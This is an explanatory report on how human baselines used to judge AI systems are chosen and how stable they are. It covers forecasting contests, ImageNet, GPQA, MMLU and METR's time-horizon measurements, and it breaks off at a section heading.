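# Comparing AI with human experts: how stable is the human baseline?

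## What it means to compare an AI with a competent human

Developers, researchers and regulators often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing its score on a task with the scores of people who are good at that task. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people, used as the reference for the AI's score. *Baseliners* are the people who do the task to produce the baseline. Claims that a system is "expert level" or "superhuman" usually rest on such a comparison, so they depend on every decision made in producing the baseline.

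For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a cup in spring 2026 in which entrants put probabilities on future events. One of its bots, which paired Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a news service, came 33rd. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this puts it in the top 3% of the 1,130 people who took part. The bot also came 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on most of the questions, which is below the middle. The same forecasts look excellent or mediocre depending on whether the occasional entrants are counted.

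### The choices inside a baseline

Anyone who builds a baseline has to decide which people to test, under what conditions, which answers to count as correct, and how to summarize the results as a number.

Which people an AI should be compared with depends on the claim being made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition in general, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, needed specialists. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks, from organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. On a research problem, a system could outscore nearly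 every adult in a sample like DeepMind's and still score below all 24 specialists.

The conditions under which people are tested can affect a human baseline as much as the choice of people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks to 153 participants. Some images appeared for 80 milliseconds and others stayed until the participant moved on, and the question came either before the image or only after it. In the main online study, human accuracy ranged from 66.9% when participants saw the image briefly and got the question afterwards to 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the lower baseline and 6 beat the higher one, so for seven models the result depended on which baseline was used.

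The usual remedy is *matched conditions*, in which the humans and the AI get the same instructions, time, tools and incentives. Matching them is difficult. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, tire over many trials, and that people cannot switch off their background knowledge. Even the generous condition in HumanVQA fixed the size of the image on the screen. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, HumanVQA's participants scored 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95% that other researchers obtained on the full question set under another protocol. Kang and colleagues suggest that some targets were too small to make out.

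A comparison also needs a *reference standard*, the right answer used to score both sides. In forecasting, what happens eventually settles the right answer. In many professions, other experts have to decide it, and they may disagree, as the section on health advice and research reviews describes.

Finally, an evaluator can summarize human performance by reporting the average baseliner, the median, the best, or an *expert panel*, which combines several experts' answers into one by vote or discussion. TasteVal has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. Burnell and colleagues would instead report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. They are wary of using the top human score as the bar because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

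Readers often cannot tell which choices an evaluator made. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced image-question benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and about 28 others gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and the testing conditions. It also asks evaluators to explain their choice if they summarize human scores with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one used for the AI.

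### Three senses of "stable"

A baseline is *stable across people* if choosing other reasonable baseliners would give much the same result. It is *stable across conditions* if the result holds when the time, tools, format or incentives change within reasonable limits, and *stable over time* if people tested today would score about as well as the people in the original study. In each case, the human score can shift without changing the conclusion about the AI, as it did for the six strongest models in HumanVQA.

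The date of a comparison is easy to overlook because the published human score stays in the table as new AI systems are added. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

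The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions. The benchmark therefore adjusts for question difficulty and links the two through models that answered overlapping sets. The institute warns that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports further objections from superforecasters, including that developers enter many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass a fixed score by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is statistically sound. It is weaker now that several different systems have reached the score.

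### Performance and competence

If people's scores can rise by 14 points when they see the question first and look at the picture for longer, the scores don't directly measure what those people can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from *performance*, what it does when someone tests it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and he borrows a lesson from the study of infants. Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but they lack the motor control to show it, and they drop their toys without appearing to expect a fall. Their knowledge showed when experimenters gave them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones.

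Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for such obstacles on both sides, and describes three ways to make one. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Image-recognition networks are known for misreading pictures after changes that people can't see. When researchers first passed the altered pictures through a model of the retina, the changes that still fooled the networks also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.

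A comparison can also give people the machine's constraints. Networks must pick labels from a fixed list, which helps explain why they give certain abstract patterns seemingly bizarre labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and AI on different materials. People can recognise an object from a fragment of a picture down to a critical size, below which their accuracy drops sharply. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but they had been tested on fragments taken from experiments on people. When the fragments were selected for the networks instead, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

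A score can also overstate a model's ability. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did well on one class of forecasting questions because the prompt included the prediction market's estimate. The model's answers correlated with that estimate at 0.994, so it was mostly copying. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, reports a similar problem with visual puzzles. When AI models produced the correct output, they stated a correct, intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

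Whether an evaluator should measure performance or competence depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A clinic choosing a tool needs to know how well it performs in that clinic, compared with staff under their usual working conditions. Someone asking whether a system *could* do something dangerous needs to know its competence, and a low score is weak evidence that it can't until the evaluator has removed the obvious obstacles.

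### What competent people do and what they ought to do

The sentence "a competent human would have got this right" can be read statistically or normatively. The statistical reading describes how people with the stated qualifications perform, which an experiment can check. On the normative reading, the sentence is about what a person doing the job properly ought to have done, even if many people fail to do it. Road traffic law relies on this second reading when it refers to a careful and competent driver. The two readings lead to different conclusions when capable people often make mistakes. If 74% of qualified experts answer a question correctly, an AI that gets it wrong has done the same as about a quarter of them, but it may still have made a mistake that no expert should make.

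In benchmarking, the statistical reading wins by default, since researchers can recruit only the humans who exist. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looked into a study that compared ChatGPT with physicians who answered questions on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, and 22% of the physicians'. Collins downloaded the answers and found that the physicians averaged 52 words to the chatbot's 211, and that some had written a single curt line to a person worried about cancer. Yet when people discuss whether AI should replace a doctor's judgement, Collins observes, they picture a fine physician with an excellent bedside manner. (Volunteers typing on a forum are a poor sample of physicians at work, too, so this baseline is weak even on the statistical reading.)

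Part of the explanation is probably how errors come to light. Someone who reads about an AI's mistake sees the case and the right answer together, and imagines an expert giving that one case full attention, without thinking of the expert's own misses on similar cases. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. People inside the professions also overestimate human competence. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes a survey in which 828 senior executives gave a median guess of 10% for how much expert judgements vary. At one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims.

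Either reading can be right. A buyer choosing between an AI and the present staff needs the statistical comparison, while a regulator setting a minimum standard may want better work than present staff deliver. Confusing the two can lead critics to reject a system for errors that its human alternative makes more often, or a buyer to accept one because it beat people whose work was also inadequate.

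### Noise and agreement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls this kind of scatter *noise*, meaning unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. One can measure it without knowing the right answer. In Collins's example, two judges price the same thing at $200 and $400, so at least one must be wrong, whatever the correct price is. Their prices differ by $200, which is about two thirds of their $300 average. Averaging that fraction over all pairs of judges gives the noise score.

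When the correct answer is known, we can calculate how much noise adds to error. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the three authors' ideas to radiation oncology, gives the equation mean squared error = bias² + noise². Bias is the judges' average error. Suppose estimates run 3 units too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Averaging the estimates of five independent judges cuts the noise term to 16/5 but doesn't change the bias, so the total falls to 12.2.

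Noise between experts has two parts. *Level noise* is a consistent difference between experts, such as one oncologist always outlining larger areas for treatment than a colleague. *Pattern noise* is inconsistency over particular kinds of case. Part of it is *occasion noise*, which arises within a single expert from causes such as tiredness or time pressure. A baseline drawn from a few experts therefore depends on who took part and, to some degree, on the day they were tested. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can also produce wildly different results when it repeats a task.

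For judgements that fall into categories, researchers usually report *inter-rater agreement*, how often independent experts give the same judgement on the same item. Raw agreement misleads when one answer is common. Say two experts each answer "yes" on 80 of 100 items and agree on 80. Had each scattered those answers at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

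κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both experts had answered "yes" half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement of 80% would have given a kappa of 0.6. In HumanVQA, the chance-corrected agreement between one participant and the majority of the others was 0.37 after a glimpse and 0.63 when viewers were unhurried, so people were more consistent as well as more accurate under the better conditions.

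### Shared errors and panels

Two judges with similar scores may fail on quite different items. *Error overlap* is the extent to which they fail on the same items, and it can't be worked out from their accuracy alone. Suppose an expert is right 74% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.26 × 0.20 = 5.2% of items, and the expert is right on most of the items the AI gets wrong. If the AI fails only where the expert also fails, both are wrong on 20% of items, and the expert is no use as a check on the AI.

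Kang and colleagues measured overlap by counting the items on which a model and the human majority disagree, then dividing by the number expected if the model's errors fell at random. SigLIP, a model that processes the image before it receives the question, would by chance have disagreed with the glimpsing participants on about 430 items. It disagreed on about 370, a ratio of 0.87, so it tended to make errors on the same items as they did.

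The overlap between experts' errors also determines how much a panel gains over its members. If five experts are each right 74% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the AI is right 80% of the time, the AI beats each expert by six points. But if the experts vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right 88.6% of the time and beats the AI by almost nine points. That total combines the chances that exactly three experts are right (27.4%), four are right (39.0%) and all five are right (22.2%).

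Real experts share training, textbooks and blind spots, and a majority vote is less accurate when its members make the same mistakes. If all five experts are right or wrong together on 60% of the items and err independently on the rest, the vote is right 79.8% of the time. If they are right or wrong together on every item, the panel is no more accurate than one expert.

| Summary of the same five experts | Human score | AI at 80% |
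|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 74% | ahead |
| Majority vote, shared errors on three fifths of items | 79.8% | about level |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 88.6% | behind |
| Best answer on each item, independent errors | 99.9% | behind |

In the bottom row, the humans get credit whenever at least one of the five is right. This "best attempt" baseline becomes harder to beat as the number of attempts grows, and in practice somebody would have to recognise the right answer among the five.

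Whether it is fair to compare one AI with a panel of people depends on what the AI would replace. ForecastBench calculates its superforecaster score from the median of a group's forecasts, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it a bit unfair to compare a single model with that. Developers can also pool forecasts from several AI systems, but this may help little because, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes from earlier work, forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated.

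### How many experts

Even after researchers have chosen the people, the conditions and how to summarize the scores, a baseline from a few people is still an estimate. Suppose 12 experts average 74% and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the mean is 25/√12, or 7.2 points. With a sample this small, the 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors, or about 16 points, each way, from 58% to 90%. An AI score of 80% falls well within that range. Narrowing the interval to 5 points each way would take about a hundred experts, which few studies of specialists can afford.

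A separate series of Metaculus tournaments shows how both the choice of summary and sampling error can affect the comparison. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus found that nine of the ten outscored every individual bot. When it pooled the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, the professionals led by only 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points, with an interval well above zero.

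*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the team lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer round, far too little to distinguish from luck, and that four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Twelve days earlier, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) had stated that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. "Equal" fairly describes the team result but somewhat overstates how the bots did against the best individual professionals. However, Metaculus itself trusts the individual rankings less, because luck can more easily misplace someone when so many forecasters compete. For comparisons with the general public, the choice of summary hardly matters any more, since the public's median forecast on ForecastBench had already dropped from second place to 22nd by October 2025, behind many AI models.

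## Question sets: ImageNet and GPQA, and who counts as the expert

The human baseline for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s, came from two people. In ImageNet's annual competition, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. A system could name five categories for each photograph, and its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label.

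*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition, describes a test in which people saw each photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and picked five categories. Untrained people often missed the right category because they didn't know it was on the list, so the organisers relied on two people who practised first. The first practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, Google's winning system of 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the first person's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it did worse than the first person and made about half as many errors as the second. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from overlooking the right category, which suggests that more practice would have helped.

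The 5.1% became the "human error rate". In early 2015 Microsoft announced a system with an error of 4.94%, which it presented as the first to surpass people on the task. The margin was 0.16 points, but one person's errors on 1,500 images give a 95% interval from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so the result didn't clearly separate the system even from that one annotator. If the organisers had used the second annotator as the baseline, the best systems would have matched it in 2013. Giving people credit whenever either annotator was right would have put the human error at 2.4% on the 204 images that both labelled, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet, and Microsoft's system would probably have done worse than people too.

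### What five trained people scored

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with five baseliners, all of them co-authors. They first corrected the reference labels, because a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a keyboard, and a system that answers "keyboard" has made no real mistake. Three co-authors checked every category that 72 models had proposed for about 40,000 images, and found that 18% of the images from the original set had more than one correct label. In the new test, people and models had one guess per image, and any correct label counted. This removed a weakness of top-5 scoring, which lets a system that recognises a turtle score by naming all five of ImageNet's turtle categories.

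The five then trained for about two months, wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. On 1,000 images from the original set, their accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3% and averaged 95.2%. All five beat the level that systems had reached in early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, so on this measure the claim of superhuman accuracy had been premature whichever person served as the baseline. By 2020 the choice of person mattered, because the best model scored 95.5% and only three of the five did better.

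Some of the 2020 results held whichever person served as the baseline. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the weakest person scored 97.0% and the best model 95.0%. On 1,000 newer photographs, collected by other researchers who closely followed ImageNet's original procedure, the best model's score dropped to 89.6%. No person's score changed by more than a percentage point, and even the weakest person beat the model. People's errors were mostly on animals. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

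Three of the five had an advantage because they had helped write the answer key, although they then stayed away from the images for six months. The other two had never seen the images before the test, and both beat the best model on the original set. The accuracy of the labels is a larger concern. In 2014 the organisers judged about 5 of 1,500 labels (0.3%) to be wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and put the figure at about 12%. Their corrections raised the scores of models trained on ImageNet's own labels by at most 1.2 points, but raised those of general models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 points. The old labels had therefore understated the general models' ability more.

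Human annotators were not reliable either. In an earlier case study on difficult images, the same group's trained annotators reconsidered their labels where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed, and about half the time they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining errors of models that scored above 97% under multi-label scoring, about as high as the best of Shankar's five people. Nearly half of the supposed errors were acceptable answers. Another 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so a model could match the best person's score and still make obvious mistakes.

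### GPQA and its two groups of experts

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its developers describe how they made it in a post at NYU (New York University). A specialist spent roughly half an hour writing each question. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access, spending over 35 minutes on average. The team paid almost $100 an hour on average, with large bonuses for correct answers.

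The specialists' answers provided a human baseline and also tested the reference standard, since disagreement with the writer could mean that the question was faulty. Before any filtering, the specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the team found that the specialist's explanation described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35).

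The 74% is therefore an estimate of the share of questions that had an answer experts could agree on, and the developers treat it as a rough ceiling for meaningful scores on the complete set. Other researchers quote it as the experts' accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this too, and describes it as the score after discounting flawed questions, but the developers had discounted the experts' own slips.

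Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For a question to be included, both specialists had to answer it correctly, or one had to answer correctly and the other make a demonstrable mistake. In addition, no more than one of the three non-experts could have answered it correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Three human baselines for these questions are in use.

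| Group | Score on Diamond | Relation to the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who checked GPQA | 81.2% | Their correct answers helped a question qualify |
| PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% | Answered after the choice |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 21.9% | Their wrong answers helped a question qualify |

The selection rule largely determined the top and bottom rows. It allowed at most one correct non-expert answer in three, so the non-experts couldn't have scored above 33.3%, however able they were. If they had guessed at random on every question, they would have scored 25% on the complete set but only 16.7% on the questions that survived. The filter is why their 21.9% is below the 25% that random guessing would earn on a fresh attempt. The rule also required at least half of the experts' answers to be right. If new experts and non-experts with similar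 backgrounds answered the 198 questions, the experts would probably score below 81.2% and the non-experts above 21.9%.

OpenAI's experts were new people, so a lower score is expected. They may also have differed from the earlier experts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states that the company recruited experts with PhDs, but doesn't give their number or the test conditions. A personal blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), assumes that they answered questions outside their own fields, which would lower their score, but this is a guess. For comparison, *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments, reports that 74.4% of the people in its human baseline held doctorates and that its developers matched each person's expertise to the subfield of the task.

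The gap between the expert groups mattered when OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its o1 model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy". With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, almost eight points above OpenAI's own experts and four below GPQA's specialists. It scored 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry, so the comparison with PhDs could easily have come out differently depending on the field. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

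The leading models have since passed both expert baselines, 69.7% and 81.2%, so they count as expert level whichever is used. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, and by September 2026 Vals AI had stopped testing new models on Diamond because scores had levelled off near the top. All 138 entries in Vals AI's final table beat the non-experts, and 65 beat both groups of experts. Another 31, mostly older, smaller or cheaper models, score between the two expert groups, so whether they count as expert level still depends on the baseline.

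At 96.3%, a model misses about seven questions, and some of these may be faulty. The post at NYU predicts that some errors survive in Diamond, and that at the very top a model can gain points by anticipating the question writers' mistakes. Diamond also can't show that a model knows more than experts do collectively, because a question entered the set only if experts could answer it. A panel with a suitable specialist for every question should score near 100%. (Artificial Analysis still describes Diamond as a set on which experts score 65% and non-experts 34%. Those figures belong to the complete set, so they understate one human score and overstate the other.)

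### MMLU's estimated experts

The best-known expert baseline for MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from the humanities to medicine, is an estimate; no experts took the test to produce it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, puts expert accuracy at 89.8%. Where MMLU drew on a real exam, its developers used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call "an educated guess". The estimate therefore represents a hypothetical team with a top candidate in every subject. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1-preview 92.3%, so shifting the estimate by two or three points could have changed which model first beat the expert baseline.

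MMLU's other human score, 34.5%, was measured. It comes from workers without specialist training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and it is less than ten points above random guessing. Both models scored more than 50 points higher, so no plausible error in that baseline would change the result. Still, ordinary people's scores can vary with how researchers recruit them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Students recruited locally scored 80.8%, about 12 points higher than crowd workers, whether those workers described themselves as experts in English (68.5%) or not (69.0%).

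Some "human" scores are based on the combined answers of several crowd workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which systems had reportedly outperformed humans, combined its annotators' answers by majority vote. For one of its ten tasks, five workers voted on each item, and only people who had reached 65% accuracy could take part.

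### One scale for people and models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) tried to bring such results together by placing groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models. It adapted a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had devised for models alone. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from all the scores together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Policy Lab treated each human group as another model, using scores from published studies.

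| Group | Capability | Human results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performers | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

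The groups come out in the expected order, but the distances between them mean very little, because each position depends on two to four results and some of those are weak. The domain experts' position depends on one score inflated by how the questions were selected, one score from an undocumented group, and one estimate. The 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from a single computer science student. The committees' figure for PRBench Finance measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how often they were right.

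The Policy Lab got even this order only by leaving out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. With those included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. This happened because the scale bases difficulty on how AI models perform, and because different groups of people took different tests.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − capability)), and a model with a capability of 1 scores 50% on both a science exam and SimpleBench, a common-sense test of everyday reasoning. Both tests then have a difficulty of 1. Average humans scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, which gives them a capability of 1 + ln(0.837/0.163), or about 2.6. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on the science exam, which gives them a capability of about −0.3. The generalists would surely have done well on SimpleBench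 too, but the data include no score for them on it.

When the Policy Lab filled in the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans. That supports its explanation, although the guesses assume that experts have ordinary common sense. Giving the same people both kinds of test would be a sounder solution. Another approach, described in the next section, is to define difficulty by how long a task takes people.

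The AI models' positions on the scale are out of date. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, above domain experts and below committees. It scored 85.6% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, more than ten points below GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's version. The Policy Lab's statement that elite individual performance was still out of reach therefore applies to models from 2025.

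### From an exam score to untested skills

People routinely assume that experts have common sense. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly follow a story about who left the room first, and employers and patients rely on such inferences because nobody can test everything. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025), a doctor's exam result predicts performance well on medical tasks outside the exam, but an AI's may not. GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing exams, yet language models sometimes chose options that a doctor there must never choose, such as euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan. A pass mark is informative about human candidates partly because those who reach it rarely make this sort of error.

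Newer models still show uneven skills. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that in May some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI staff also laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. Top models scored around 40%. In an informal trial, people could do the task in well under half an hour. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. A multiple-choice science exam does not test that skill, and few examiners would think to check for it in a human candidate.

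Research tasks provide weaker evidence than they seem to. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, 77% on new olympiad-style questions and 25% on research tasks. But OpenAI gives no human score on the research tasks, so scientists who do well on GPQA might also have scored much lower on them. OpenAI had also discarded some tasks because its own models solved them.

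There is good evidence that scores carry over to similar questions. *VeRA* (2026) produced 871 variants of the Diamond questions, and 16 models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. If the models had only memorised the originals, their scores should have dropped. However, the variants kept the multiple-choice format and language models checked the answers, so *VeRA* does not use the result as a test of familiarity.

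Models' performance on broader skills is also correlated to some extent. Cambridge Judge Business School cites research in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' performance on 27 tasks. Epoch AI finds that common-sense mistakes are harder to find than before, and the best models now score close to the human average on SimpleBench. Epoch AI also expects models to catch many of these mistakes themselves during longer work.

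The 82% figure describes differences between models, so it offers limited evidence about how models compare with people. Suppose every model were 30 points worse at reading assembly diagrams than a person with the same exam score. The models could still rank in the same order on both tests, and the factors would explain just as much. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model with a high GPQA score to beat a weaker model on other written tasks, but not to assume it has the skills that a human with that score would have. Evaluators have to test those skills directly, especially when an exam result, such as a virology test score, informs a decision about safeguards.

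## METR's time horizons: human working time as the unit of measurement

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. A system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. "Two hours of a programmer's work" has a meaning independent of the calculation, unlike a score of 2.54 on the Policy Lab's scale.

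METR first charted time horizons against the release dates of AI models in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development and that the *New York Times* likened it to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They also point out that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. The estimate depends partly on whom METR timed and on how METR handled tasks that nobody finished.

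### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each longer task has written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail. METR hires people as baseliners, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task.

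METR then excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours. METR would record the task's length as 60 minutes, which is the cube root of the product of the three successful times (30 × 60 × 120 = 216,000).

The AI attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t:

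logit p = α − β log₂(t)

The logit of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The number α sets the AI's success on one-minute tasks, and β is how much the logit falls each time the human time doubles. Setting the logit to zero gives log₂(t) = α/β, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, an AI with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On a 32-minute task, log₂(t) is 5, the logit is 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2, and the predicted chance of success is 77%. On a 512-minute task, the logit is −1.2 and the chance is 23%. An 80% chance of success requires a logit of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is only 26 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work would judge this system very differently by its 80% horizon than by its 50% horizon.

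METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Their success rate can also vary widely between tasks that take people a similar time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

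### The baseliners and the missing times

The baseliners are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. The baseliners also start each task without prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and expects someone who already knows the project to need less time.

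According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked valid human measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite, or about 66 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded. In those cases METR uses an expert's estimate. The gaps are concentrated among the long tasks, where the strongest models are now tested. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR therefore relied on estimates for about 84% of these long tasks and, by subtraction, about a fifth of the others.

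Both measured and estimated times are noisy. In an analysis from March 2026, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task recorded as 12 hours from an estimate could easily be a 4-hour task or a 40-hour one. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise, but this isn't possible for tasks that have only an estimate.

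The horizons of the strongest models are correspondingly uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR produces such intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and the AI's attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. This procedure treats each human time as exact, so even this wide interval leaves out the error in the human times.

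### How the human side moves the horizon

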